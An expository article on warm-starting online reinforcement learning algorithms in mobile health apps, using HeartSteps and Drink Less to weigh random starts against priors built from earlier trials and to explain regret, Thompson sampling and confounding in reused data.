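# Warm-Starting Online Reinforcement Learning from Earlier Trials in Adaptive Health Interventions

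## Adaptive health interventions and the problem of the first weeks

Warm-starting means starting an online reinforcement learning algorithm with data, estimates or a decision rule from earlier work. An online reinforcement learning algorithm chooses actions, observes the results and updates its rule for choosing while it is in use. Health researchers have adopted this method for phone apps that send people prompts. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists deployments for physical activity, medication adherence, chronic pain, cannabis use, oral health and diet. Such an app makes the same small decision many times a week, and it starts with almost no evidence about what works for each new user. Earlier trials of the same app, or of a similar one, can supply some of that evidence.

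On the first day of a trial of walking prompts, a participant might be at work at half past twelve. The weather is dry, and her wristband has counted few steps since breakfast. The app can send a message suggesting a short walk, or send nothing. A well-timed message may get her walking, but a badly timed one could interrupt a meeting, and repeated interruptions may lead her to mute or delete the app. The algorithm has her location and step count but no record of how she responds to messages, because she has never received one. It must still set a probability of sending a message, and it will face the same choice again later that day.

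An app of this kind delivers a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), a health intervention that repeatedly decides, from a person's current situation, whether and how to offer support. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) describe its parts in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. Decision points, or decision times, are the moments when a message might be useful. A decision rule uses data from the phone and wristband to choose among the available options, which usually include doing nothing. The message is meant to improve a near-term result, such as steps in the next half hour, which should in turn improve a long-term one, such as heart health. Qian and colleagues also warn that notifications interrupt people and that repetition leads to habituation, in which a person stops noticing them. They advise sending no more than the desired effect requires.

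The field is still young. A scoping review, *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, found 62 JITAIs for adults, targeting behaviours from fluid intake to gambling, and 71% of them aimed to evaluate feasibility, acceptability or usability. Many of the studies a new app might draw on therefore set out to learn whether people would use the intervention rather than when a message works.

### States, actions, rewards and regret

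Reinforcement learning describes the half-past-twelve decision in terms of a state, an action and a reward. The state, $S_t$, is the set of variables that describe the person's situation at decision time $t$, here the time of day, location, weather and recent steps. The action, $A_t$, is the option the algorithm selects, here 1 for a prompt and 0 for none. The reward, $R_t$, is a number that is higher when the result is better, such as the step count over the following 30 minutes. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy might send a prompt with probability 0.7 on a dry evening at home and 0.2 at noon in the office. An online algorithm updates the policy after each batch of results, so it produces a sequence of policies.

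Regret measures how much this learning costs. It is the reward lost by following the learning algorithm in place of the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{best policy}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{algorithm}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t\Big]$$

If the best policy would yield 300 steps on average after each decision time and the algorithm yields 280, then a week with five decisions a day adds 35 × 20 = 700 steps of regret. In a real trial nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical problems in deployed systems, makes this point and also notes that an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee on its cumulative regret can still perform very poorly at the start, while data are few. The second point matters more here, because the guarantee covers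 the whole run and a participant may drop out after the first two weeks.

Regret arises because the algorithm can use each decision for either exploitation, choosing the action that looks best on present evidence, or exploration, choosing an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn about it. If the app stops prompting her at lunchtime after two failures, it will never learn whether those were just two bad days, but testing lunchtime for weeks would mean interrupting her repeatedly.

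### Bandits, Markov decision processes and the price of looking ahead

A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that uses the current situation to choose the action with the best immediate result, ignoring later effects. The term also refers to the kind of problem this approach suits, in which today's action does not affect tomorrow's state. In a Markov decision process, actions can affect later states, so a prompt at noon can change how receptive the person is at six. The next state depends only on the present state and action. The aim is to maximize the expected sum of present and future rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each later reward. The Q-function gives the expected value of that sum for each action in each state. A discount factor of 0.9 per decision corresponds to looking about $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ decisions ahead, or two days at five decisions a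 day.

Prompting belongs to the second type of problem because messages can tire people. Gazi and colleagues argue that a bandit is unlikely to be an accurate model when one person receives a long sequence of decisions. Designers still use bandits because data are limited.

A full model of a Markov decision process has many more unknowns than a bandit. Suppose that three yes-or-no variables describe the state, which makes eight states, and that there are two actions. A bandit needs 16 average rewards. The full model needs those 16 and also, for each of the 16 pairs of state and action, the probabilities of moving to each of the eight states next, which adds 16 × 7 = 112 unknowns. A 90-day trial with five decisions a day yields at most 450 decision times per person, and the person will be driving or not wearing the wristband at some of them. If each reward also carries independent noise of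 the same size, a discounted sum of rewards with $\gamma=0.9$ has about 5.3 times the variance of a single reward, so estimating its average equally well takes about five times as many observations. Simpler models, such as linear ones, have fewer unknowns but require further assumptions about how people behave.

*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) reports that most recently deployed personalized JITAIs use bandits that don't explicitly model how the person changes. Their designers add hand-made variables, such as the number of recent prompts, to account for some of the fatigue that prompts cause. The ADAPT trial, which Liu and colleagues scheduled to begin in fall 2026, instead uses an algorithm that plans ahead over weeks. Its reward is a weekly questionnaire score on how people feel about being active, so 12 decisions share a single result. To make this harder learning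 problem feasible with 75 participants over 36 weeks, the team restricts the model with a causal diagram drawn by experts and takes its starting estimates from an earlier trial.

### Thompson sampling and probability clipping

Many of these apps choose their actions by Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson. The rule is to choose each action with the probability that it is the best one, given current beliefs. "Beliefs" here means a probability distribution over unknown quantities, in this case the average rewards. The distribution before any data from the person is the prior, and the updated one is the posterior. For a choice between prompt and no prompt in state $s$, with $r(s,a)$ for the average reward of action $a$, the probability of sending is

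$$\pi_t(1\mid s)=\Pr\big(r(s,1)>r(s,0)\;\big|\;\text{prior and data before } t\big).$$

Suppose the app currently estimates that a prompt raises the reward by 0.1, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that the true effect is above zero is then 0.69, and the app sends a prompt with that probability. If later data leave the estimate at 0.1 but cut the standard deviation to 0.05, the probability rises to 0.98, so the app explores less without needing a preset schedule.

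On the first day the formula has only the prior to use, and a prior centered on zero gives a sending probability of 0.5. How far the probability then moves depends on how strong the prior is. If the prior is nearly flat, the first results count for almost everything. If prompts also make no difference to this person, then after an initial period of sending at 0.5, the probability is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time it falls below 0.25 or above 0.75 from noise alone. Nearly the same happens when a real effect is small compared with the day-to-day variation in someone's steps, as it usually is in this field. One participant gets a prompt at nearly every opportunity and another gets almost none, though neither pattern reflects anything about them. An informative prior, which is a starting distribution built from earlier data or expert knowledge, reduces these swings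 whether or not it is right about the person.

Most trial teams also apply probability clipping, which keeps the chance of each action above a fixed minimum. Liu and colleagues keep ADAPT's sending probability between 0.1 and 0.9 so that the algorithm keeps exploring and statisticians can analyze the data afterwards. With five decision times a day and a minimum of 0.1, a person whom prompts don't help still receives one about every other day.

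### HeartSteps

HeartSteps, a phone app and wristband system that encourages walking, is the main example in the following sections. Its developers have revised and redeployed it over about a decade, using data from each version to design the next, and have documented the process more fully than most teams.

HeartSteps V1 was a micro-randomized trial, in which each participant is randomized again at every decision time, often hundreds of times. The repetition lets researchers compare a person's steps after a prompt with the same person's steps at similar moments without one. Randomization balances unmeasured influences across those moments, as it does across patients in a drug trial. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (Seewald, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37 people completed V1, with five decision times a day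 for 42 days. That makes 210 decision times per person and 7,770 in all. Because the comparison runs within people as well as between them, the planners needed only 32 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect.

The system did not learn during V1. At each decision time it chose its action at random, with fixed probabilities that did not depend on context or earlier responses. It skipped this step when a suggestion would have been unsafe or pointless: when the phone's sensors indicated driving, when the person was already walking or had just finished, or when the person had switched suggestions off for a few hours.

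Qian and colleagues give the full breakdown of those probabilities in V1: a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, an anti-sedentary suggestion (stand up, stretch, move briefly) with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), in which Peng Liao and colleagues set out the algorithm for the next version, gives the chance of a tailored suggestion in V1 as 0.30, which covers walking suggestions alone. The survey by Gazi and colleagues counts both types and gives a 60-40 split between "some type of activity suggestion" and none. Qian and colleagues explain that the total was so high because the team wanted people to see two suggestions a day, and pilot testing showed that about one a day went unseen in a bag or coat pocket. The team therefore raised the average to three.

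In HeartSteps V2, an algorithm decided when to send walking suggestions and a separate procedure handled the anti-sedentary messages, so 0.30 is the V1 figure to compare with V2. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as adults with newly diagnosed stage 1 hypertension (a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89). *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists further differences from V1, including a new city, a new wristband and a variable for how much people used the app, which V1 had not recorded.

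| | HeartSteps V1 | HeartSteps V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 42 days | 90 days |
| Participants | Sedentary adults | Adults with stage 1 hypertension |
| Place | Michigan | Seattle |
| Step counter | Jawbone | Fitbit |
| Decision times for walking suggestions | Five a day | Five a day |
| Probability of a walking suggestion | Fixed at 0.30 | Variable, between 0.1 and 0.8 |

The V2 algorithm was a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling that learned separately for each person. To account partly for a prompt's later effects, its designers fitted one Markov decision process to the pooled V1 data and used it to estimate how much a prompt now would lower or raise later rewards. They included that estimate in the reward along with the logarithm of the next half hour's steps. The V1 data also supplied the prior. Each participant first wore the wristband for at least a week with no prompts. *Did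 we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed data from 91 users of the algorithm, describes a week of fixed sending probabilities before the algorithm took over.

V3 and HeartSteps II are separate studies with similar names. Meng and colleagues describe V3 as a 270-day trial that began in October 2019 and used the V2 algorithm. HeartSteps II is a year-long study of adults with overweight or obesity.

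### Possible starts

Until the participant at her desk has provided enough data, her sending probability has to be set some other way. The simplest choice is a random start, an opening period in which the system chooses actions with fixed probabilities that ignore what is known about the person. V1 was in effect a random start that lasted 42 days. A random start needs no earlier trial and cannot carry over an earlier trial's mistakes, but it prompts her as often in a meeting as on a free afternoon.

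An expert rule uses judgment where data are missing, for example by sending a prompt at lunchtime if the person has taken few steps and it is not raining. Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for HeartSteps II, argue that data from phones and wristbands are too noisy and sparse to learn from alone, so even a reinforcement learning app benefits from basing its first policy on behavioral theory. Their app uses a simple rule for weekly exercise goals. The next goal is 20 minutes more than the person managed this week, up to a ceiling of 150. Someone who did 60 minutes gets a goal of 80, and someone who was ill and did 10 gets 30. The rule responds sensibly from the first week, but it never adjusts the increment to 15 or 30 minutes for a person whom that would suit better. Theory is less help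 with timing, because the classic theories of health behavior, they write, describe fixed relationships and explain little about how influences shift from one moment to the next, which a prompting rule has to get right.

A team with an earlier trial can instead estimate the best policy from its data and install that policy unchanged. A frozen policy is predictable, and the team can inspect every probability before the first participant enrolls. This approach works extremely well in some fields. Gazi and colleagues cite the program that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo, which its developers trained entirely in simulation and then raced with no further learning. They could do so because the simulator was faithful and the game stayed the same, but health trials have neither advantage. According to the survey, fixed policies from earlier data are often suboptimal for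 new recipients because populations, technology and the content of the intervention all change between deployments. If office workers in the first trial liked lunchtime prompts and a new participant hates them, a frozen policy will keep sending them for as long as she stays in the trial.

A warm start that keeps learning begins with the same earlier data but lets new data revise what was learned from them. One version trains a policy or a Q-function on stored data and then adjusts it during use, an approach called offline-to-online learning. Another, used in HeartSteps V2, turns the earlier trial's data into a prior and updates it with each person's results. The aim is to make reasonable decisions from the first day and still be able to correct errors. How quickly errors are corrected depends on how much weight the designers give the old data, which they have to decide before they have any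 data from the new participants.

In practice, teams mix these options. ADAPT has a prior from an earlier micro-randomized trial, but Liu and colleagues specify that the app will send suggestions with probability 0.5 for the first week, so the earlier trial doesn't influence a participant's suggestions until week two.

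## What a random start costs participants and what it provides

The usual objection to a random start is that badly chosen prompts in the first days will drive people away before the algorithm has learned anything about them. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao and colleagues use this argument to justify an informative prior. They write that people "can lose interest and disengage quickly", so an algorithm that needs many interactions is impractical. Gazi and colleagues also warn that poor delivery can lead a person to remove the app. Neither team tests the claim, which assumes that badly timed prompts annoy people or repeated prompts stop registering, and that people then respond less, mute the notifications and eventually leave. Researchers have good evidence for some of these steps and almost none for others. Leong and Chakraborty (2023), who reviewed how micro-randomized trials measure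 engagement, note that what determines engagement has received too little attention.

### From an annoying prompt to a deleted app

People complain about interruptions. In *Understanding Disengagement in Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions*, Park and Lee (2023) gave 54 Korean college students an app that sounded an alarm after 50 minutes of sitting and paid about ten US cents for walking 100 steps within ten minutes. The students received about four alarms a day for eight weeks. They completed 53% of the walks in the first week, 31% in the second, 16% in the fourth and 22% in the last. They opened the app 4.21 times a day at first and 1.49 times a day by the end. Most of the decline came in the first month, when a learning algorithm would still have had little data on them.

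Park and Lee interviewed 30 of the students afterwards. One had lost concentration when the alarm went off during a practice exam, grew irritated after several repeats and ended up ignoring it. Others were bored by the identical sound and message, distrusted the step counter or found the payments too small. These reasons are self-reported, and because every student had the same alarms, the study can't separate the effect of interruptions from fading novelty. Students also differed widely. The 12 with the most self-control and the least tendency to boredom recovered to 63% by week eight, while the 19 most easily bored fell to 7%. All 54 stayed in the data throughout, so the study is evidence about people responding less but not about people leaving.

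There is experimental evidence that people's response to activity messages weakens over time. HeartSteps V1 involved 44 adults, 37 of whom completed it. At the start of the study, a walking suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by 271 steps, or 107%. Averaged over the six weeks, the gain was 59 steps, or 24%. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a trial with 93 students, reported an initial gain of 729 steps a day, which then declined. Because the trials randomized who got a message and when, these effects are causal estimates. The reason for the decline is less certain, since nobody can randomize how long a person has been in a study. The messages may have worn people out, or the novelty of the whole app may have faded.

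Liao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the messages by calculating each person's recent dose in V1. The dose is a running count in which a message loses 5% of its weight at every decision time, so it keeps 77% of its original weight after a day and 17% after a week. At higher doses, suggestions appeared to have a smaller immediate effect, and later rewards were lower. Chance produced much of the variation in dose, so this is better evidence of burden than the decline over weeks. It is still imperfect because everyone's dose starts at zero and builds up over the first days.

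The result was less clear for Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) analyzed 349 users whom the app randomized every evening for 30 days, with a 60% chance of a notification. Users opened the app within the hour on 12 to 13% of evenings with a notification and on 4% without. The estimated effect shrank by 0.7% a day, or 18% over the month, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about 40%. Bell and colleagues also compared the effect on evenings after a notification with the effect on evenings after none, which tests habituation directly because the previous evening's notification was also randomized. The effect was 5% smaller after a notification, but this interval was also too wide to show whether users had habituated.

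The idea that unwelcome prompts lead participants to mute an app is largely an assumption. Drink Less users could switch off notifications in their phone settings, which the developers could not control. But Bell and colleagues studied app opening and disengagement as outcomes, and Park and Lee measured app use and completed walks. Neither study estimates how much one more unwelcome prompt raises the chance of muting.

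Bell and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on dropout. Alongside the 349 users with random notifications, they assigned 120 to a fixed daily notification and 97 to none. They counted a user as disengaged from the first day of a week without opening the app. The median time to disengagement was 11 days with random notifications, 11 with fixed ones and 7 with none. By day 23, 66%, 69% and 73% had disengaged, respectively. These differences were compatible with chance (p = .42). The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that one random notification a day drives people away, but it recruited about 600 people instead of the planned 2,000 and could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also had no group with well-timed notifications, so it can't show how bad timing affects dropout.

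Attrition is high even without a learning algorithm. *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, the trial's protocol, reports that half of 19,233 existing Drink Less users had disengaged after 22 days. A team that loses half its participants in three weeks therefore can't attribute that loss to the random start without a comparison group. The decisive experiment would randomly assign new users to a random or a warm start and count how many leave. None of these studies did this.

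Poor early decisions reduce the benefit to participants even if nobody drops out. Suggestions in V1 worked best at the beginning, so a random start sends suggestions at arbitrary times on the days when participants are most responsive. A random start also measures the effect at its peak, and an algorithm that treats the first week's estimate as permanent will prompt too often later.

### Engagement as a state that prompts change

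An algorithm that plans around burden needs a model of it. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, Eric Pulick and colleagues represent a person's capacity to follow recommendations as a single number, the engagement state $x_t$. With one possible recommendation a day, their equations are

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+c\,d_t+w_t,\qquad \Pr(d_t=1\mid x_t,u_t=1)=\sigma(x_t+\mu).$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the app makes the recommendation and $d_t$ is 1 if the person follows it. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient $a$ sets how much of today's state carries over to tomorrow, $b$ is the effect of being asked, $c$ is the effect of doing the activity, $\mu$ reflects how readily the person follows this recommendation, and $w_t$ is random noise.

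A person with $b=-0.4$, $c=0.6$ and $\mu=-0.5$ whose state today is 0 follows a recommendation with probability 0.38. If she ignores it, her expected state tomorrow is −0.4 and her chance of following the next one drops to 0.29. If she follows it, her expected state is 0.2 and the chance rises to 0.43. Asking improves her future engagement on average only when she is more than two-thirds likely to comply, because the expected gain from the activity must exceed the burden of being asked. Under these numbers, repeated requests at bad moments lower her engagement and make the next request less likely to succeed.

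The reward adds points for each recommendation the person follows and subtracts a penalty when the state is low:

$$r_t=\rho\,d_t-\beta\,\sigma(\beta_0-x_t).$$

The model does not include permanent dropout. The penalty stands in for that risk, and the designer chooses its size $\beta$ and the level $\beta_0$ around which it takes effect.

Pulick and colleagues fitted the equations to a micro-randomized trial in which 16 office workers received a prompt to stand, a prompt to move or no message each working hour. The estimates suggested that prompts lower engagement, with prompts to move lowering it more than prompts to stand, and that complying raises it. They drew 100 synthetic patients from the fitted model and simulated 730 days of daily recommendations for each, adding an invented "motivating" action that earns no reward but can raise engagement. Their own algorithm, UCB-BOLD, plans ahead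 and tries an uncertain action only while that action could still be the best. The table gives each method's average regret among the patients it served worst, on a scale where choosing at random scores about 1.

| Method | Worst-served half | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Q-learning, which plans without a model of the patient | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Bandit | 0.40 | 0.74 |
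| Better of two fixed recommendations | 0.53 | 1.01 |

For the worst-served tenth of patients, giving the same recommendation every day did no better than choosing at random, so replacing a random start with a simple fixed rule may not help them. Under some settings, though, simple methods sufficed for up to about half of the patients, because one action was best for them nearly all the time. These simulations set the penalty for low engagement to zero, so the advantage of planning comes from keeping people willing to comply, not from preventing dropout. Pulick and colleagues didn't test their equations against alternatives, and they applied hourly data to daily decisions. The results show how much planning helps if engagement works as their equations assume, but data from 16 people can't establish that it does.

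The same work bounds the error in the estimated parameters when the app makes a fixed share $r$ of its decisions at random. Over $T$ days, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/(r\sqrt{T})$, so halving the random share requires four times as many days for the same guarantee. However, regret grows in proportion to time for as long as the random decisions continue. A random start stops after a week or two, which limits this regret, but it also stops producing the data that would reveal a later change in the person.

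### What the algorithm loses when a person leaves

A participant who leaves a 90-day trial after 11 days provides data from at most 55 of the 450 possible decision times. An estimate of her response from those data alone has a standard error almost three times as large as one from the full trial. The algorithm cannot correct a mistake about her after she leaves. If the reward is the step count in the half hour after each decision, it also does not account for her leaving.

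Dropout also affects newcomers when an algorithm pools data across participants, because the people who stay contribute most of the data. Suppose that prompts add 100 steps for half the participants, who all stay for 90 days, and subtract 50 steps for the other half, who all leave after 11. The true average effect across participants is 25 steps, but the pooled average over all decision times is about 84. The algorithm would therefore prompt newcomers often, including those who walk less when prompted. Muted phones cause a different error, because the system records prompts that the person never saw and treats her as unresponsive to them.

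The same selection also affects later analyses of the data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* modeled HeartSteps II data from ten participants, chosen partly because they had less than 40% of key measurements missing. That choice makes sense for fitting a detailed model, but a warm start built on such a model would reflect people who kept using the app, while the next trial will also enroll people who stop using it.

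### What random choices provide

Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed the micro-randomized trial to supply the evidence on timing that behavioral theories lack. Its advantage over ordinary app records is that the researchers know the probability of every action. If an app prompts people mostly when they are about to walk anyway, a simple comparison of steps with and without prompts will credit the prompts with those walks. With known probabilities $p_t$, an analyst can remove the distortion by weighting each observation:

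$$\widehat{\text{effect}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\frac{A_tR_t}{p_t}-\frac{(1-A_t)R_t}{1-p_t}\right].$$

If a prompt had a 25% chance of being sent at some moment and was sent, the analysis counts that moment four times, because it also represents similar moments when, by chance, no prompt was sent. When the probabilities are known and lie strictly between 0 and 1, this weighting gives an estimate of the immediate effect that is correct on average, even if the analyst does not know what else affects walking.

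The estimate becomes unstable when an action is rare. If rewards vary equally with and without prompts, the noise variance is roughly proportional to $1/p+1/(1-p)$, which is 4 at a prompt probability of 0.5 and 101 at 0.01. The estimate therefore needs about 25 times as much data at 0.01 to be equally precise. Liao and colleagues clipped V2's probabilities for this reason. A random start goes further by giving every action a substantial chance whenever the app may act, even in situations where a learned policy would almost never try it.

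Thompson sampling also produces known probabilities, but it may not offer the same benefit. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that pool participants' data, in settings where responses change over time or the algorithm's model is wrong. It shows that many standard estimators can then fail to converge to a single value, however many people take part. In simple cases, an estimated treatment effect is positive in some repetitions of the same trial and negative in others.

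Chance in the early data can cause this. In two large trials of the same app, prompts might make no difference on the first day, but noise could lead the first trial's algorithm to prompt heavily and the second's to prompt rarely. If heavy prompting tires people, prompts will look harmful in the first trial and helpful in the second, and each analysis will accurately describe its own trial. Fixed probabilities prevent this because early results can't change later treatment. Zhang and colleagues also prove that common analyses remain consistent if the algorithm's policies settle on the same values across repetitions, so learning is compatible with replicable analysis. Designers have to build that property into a learning algorithm, whereas a fixed randomization scheme already has it.

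Randomized data are also unusually easy to reuse. Liao and colleagues used the V1 data to set V2's prior, choose the algorithm's variables, and build a simulator for testing the algorithm. Bell and colleagues have published the Drink Less data and suggest using them to warm-start a future algorithm.

### Today's participants and the next trial's

The person who goes through a random start gets little of this benefit. With five decisions a day, a random week yields 35 observations. If prompts are sent with probability 0.5, the standard error of her estimated effect is about 0.34 standard deviations of the reward, while a typical prompt effect might be 0.1, so one week of data is too little to tell whether prompts help her. Pooling her data with 99 other people's weeks lowers the standard error to about 0.03, which is small enough to detect an average effect of that size. The data are therefore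 mostly useful for improving the pooled algorithm and helping people who enroll later.

*The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) analyzes this conflict mathematically. In its setup, an algorithm learns over $T$ decisions in a first trial, and the team uses the data to choose a fixed policy for a second. The first group's loss is the cumulative regret, and the second group's is the simple regret, which is the average reward per decision that they miss because their policy isn't the best one. If the two trials have the same design, an algorithm can come close to the best possible rate for both kinds of regret.

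Teams rarely repeat a design exactly. Suppose the first trial's algorithm can't use location, and prompts do slightly worse than silence on average. A good algorithm will soon stop prompting. The team then adds location for the second trial and wants to know whether prompts help people at home, but the algorithm has stopped collecting the data that would answer the question. A change of reward has the same effect, for instance if clinicians decide after the first trial that the response rate should count as well as the healthy behavior. Xu and colleagues prove that with such changes, in the worst case,

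$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}]\times\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\text{cumulative regret}]}\;\geq\;\text{a constant}.$$

An algorithm that holds cumulative regret to the best achievable rate, $\sqrt{T}$, can't bring simple regret below the order of $T^{-1/4}$. Purely random choices would bring it to the order of $T^{-1/2}$. For 10,000 decisions, ignoring constants, these values are 0.1 and 0.01.

The remedy is to mix some random decisions into the first trial. If $n$ of its decisions are random, the first group loses an amount proportional to $n$, and the second group, over $T'$ decisions, loses an amount proportional to $T'/\sqrt{n}$. The sum is smallest when $n$ is proportional to $T'^{2/3}$, so the best amount of randomness depends on how long the second trial will be. For a first trial of 8,000 decisions, about the size of V1, the formula gives 400 random decisions, or 5%, if the second trial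 is equally long. If the second will make a million decisions, the first should be entirely random. If the second will make fewer than about 850, extra randomness isn't worth the loss to the first group. These figures leave out constants and the number of situations and actions, so they show how the best amount of randomness changes with the length of the second trial, but a team shouldn't use them as exact settings.

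Xu and colleagues ran two simulations designed to make the conflict severe. A standard bandit's average regret in the first task shrank toward zero, but the policy learned from its data for the second task never improved. When 10% of choices were random, the second policy's regret went to zero, but the first group's average regret stayed at a constant level above zero.

Adding the two losses treats a step lost by today's participant as equal to a step gained by a later one. This value judgment is easier to defend for volunteers who agreed to a trial with random prompts than for people who downloaded an app for help. In the Drink Less study, 40% of users didn't consent to take part.

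### When each start makes sense

Whether a random start is acceptable depends mostly on how much harm a wrong action could do. An unneeded walking suggestion takes a few seconds of attention, so a week of them is a small burden in exchange for clean data. A random start is much harder to justify if a wrong choice could injure someone or withhold support in a crisis. If only some options or moments are dangerous, a team can exclude those and randomize the rest, as V1 did by excluding times when participants were driving.

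The effect of a random week also depends on how long participants stay in the trial. The week takes up 8% of a 90-day trial and 17% of a 42-day one, but for a user who leaves after 11 days, it is nearly two-thirds of the intervention she receives. High early attrition therefore favors a warm start even if the prompts don't cause people to leave, because many users will never reach the personalized period. A long trial with good retention can make up for what participants lose in a random week, especially if further trials will follow.

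A warm start also needs relevant earlier data. The best source is a trial that randomized the same messages among similar people and recorded the variables the new algorithm will use. After such a trial, another random start would largely repeat work already done. But if the earlier app always prompted at noon, its records contain nothing about how people respond to evening prompts, and if only its most committed users remained, there is little data on the people most likely to leave. New messages and new sensors leave similar gaps. A team can warm-start the decisions that the earlier trial covered and randomize the rest.

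## Choosing and checking the earlier data

To decide what to reuse, a team has to compare the earlier trial's records with its plan for the new trial. Gazi and colleagues, in their framework for digital twins, call the differences "data-deployment mismatches". They recommend drawing a diagram of the new trial, with arrows from causes to effects, and identifying the arrows that the team can't estimate from the old data. The checks below start with randomization, because without it every estimate of a prompt's effect is in doubt.

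### Randomized actions and recorded probabilities

The earlier trial should have randomized every action and recorded the probability of choosing it each time. Otherwise, a confounder (a common cause of the action and the outcome) can distort the estimated effect.

Suppose an old app sent most of its prompts when the user's calendar was free but did not save the calendar data. Over the next half hour, people walk 400 steps if they are free and 100 if they are busy, whether or not the app prompts them. They are free half the time, and the app prompts them at 80% of free moments and 20% of busy ones. The average in the records will be 340 steps after a prompt and 160 without one. The prompts caused none of this 180-step difference, and more records would narrow the error bars without correcting the estimate.

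A warm start from data like these can be worse than none. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) simulated an online algorithm with and without stored data that had hidden confounders. When the algorithm treated the stored data as unconfounded, it confidently chose the wrong action, did much worse than it did without stored data, and needed many new observations to recover. A third version avoided this false confidence by using the stored data only to set upper limits on rewards, with a margin for confounding.

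Confounded records are more useful if the new system can observe variables that the old one did not record. Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data* that such records can reduce regret, by an amount that depends on how many of the relevant variables they contain. The method in *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2025) assumes that the online system observes every variable that was hidden in the earlier data. In the example above, an app that now reads the calendar would meet that condition, but few apps can observe mood or family demands.

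A trial in which a learning algorithm chose the actions passes this check if the system logged the algorithm's probabilities. But earlier results influenced later actions, which can bias simple averages. Suppose prompts have no effect and each result is equally likely to be +1 or −1. An algorithm tries a prompt once, stops if the result is −1, and tries once more if it is +1. The expected average result for prompts is then −0.25 instead of zero, because only a good first result gets averaged with a second one. Weighting by the logged probabilities corrects this only if the algorithm always has some chance of choosing each action.

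Algorithms that pool data also create dependence between participants. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considered versions of the toothbrushing app Oralytics that would learn from one user at a time, from groups of four, or from all 72 expected users together. With full pooling, one person's unusual week can change the messages that others receive. An analysis that treats the 72 histories as independent may therefore understate the error in its estimates.

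The log must also separate prompts withheld by chance from prompts withheld because the person was driving. Only those withheld by chance can be fairly compared with prompts the app sent.

### Matching actions, variables, rewards and decision times

Even closely related trials measure things differently. Both ADAPT trials offer cardiac rehabilitation patients activity suggestions twice a day, and the earlier trial randomized these suggestions with probability 0.5, but Liu and colleagues had to find stand-ins for several variables. They use step counts from the earlier trial in place of the active minutes that the new one will record. The new trial also adds a morning question about how patients expect their next activity to feel, for which the stand-in is the previous evening's answer. A stand-in works well if the two measures rise and fall together, as steps and active minutes do for walkers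 but not for people who swim or cycle.

Mismatches between the earlier data and the new trial do the most damage in parts of the algorithm that aren't updated during the new trial. ADAPT's algorithm uses a formula to infer how useful a person finds the app from page views, wristband wear and completed daily surveys. Liu and colleagues estimated the formula's coefficients from the earlier trial and will hold them fixed for all 36 weeks, because estimating them for each participant would add too much noise early on. If page views relate differently to usefulness among the new participants, the algorithm won't use the new trial's data to correct the formula.

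Changing the reward can change the apparent effect of the same prompt. If a message sent just before one o'clock leads someone to take their three o'clock walk at one instead, a reward that counts steps for the next half hour rises, while one that counts steps for the next four hours stays the same. Gazi and colleagues describe a harder case, a later version of HeartSteps whose reward is how people feel about being active. No earlier version had measured this, so the team uses a statistical model to infer it from people's prompted and unprompted activity. The starting estimates then depend on that model as well as on the data.

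Decision times also matter, because an effect measured at five chosen times a day may not hold for a notification that arrives when someone walks into a supermarket. If a message is new, the old data contain no estimate of its effect.

### Covering the relevant situations

The earlier data must also include each action in each kind of situation that the new algorithm will be used in. *A Unified Framework of Policy Learning for Contextual Bandit with Confounding Bias* (2023) lists partial coverage of actions, along with confounding and missing observations, as the main obstacles to learning from stored data.

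*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that can send a notification when a person with hypertension arrives at a grocery store or restaurant. If recruitment starts in summer, the early data contain no cold days, but the app will still need a sending probability on the first cold day. The team's rules use the probability for the nearest category, such as "cool", or an average over the categories in the data. These rules keep the app running, but they rely on assumptions about cold days.

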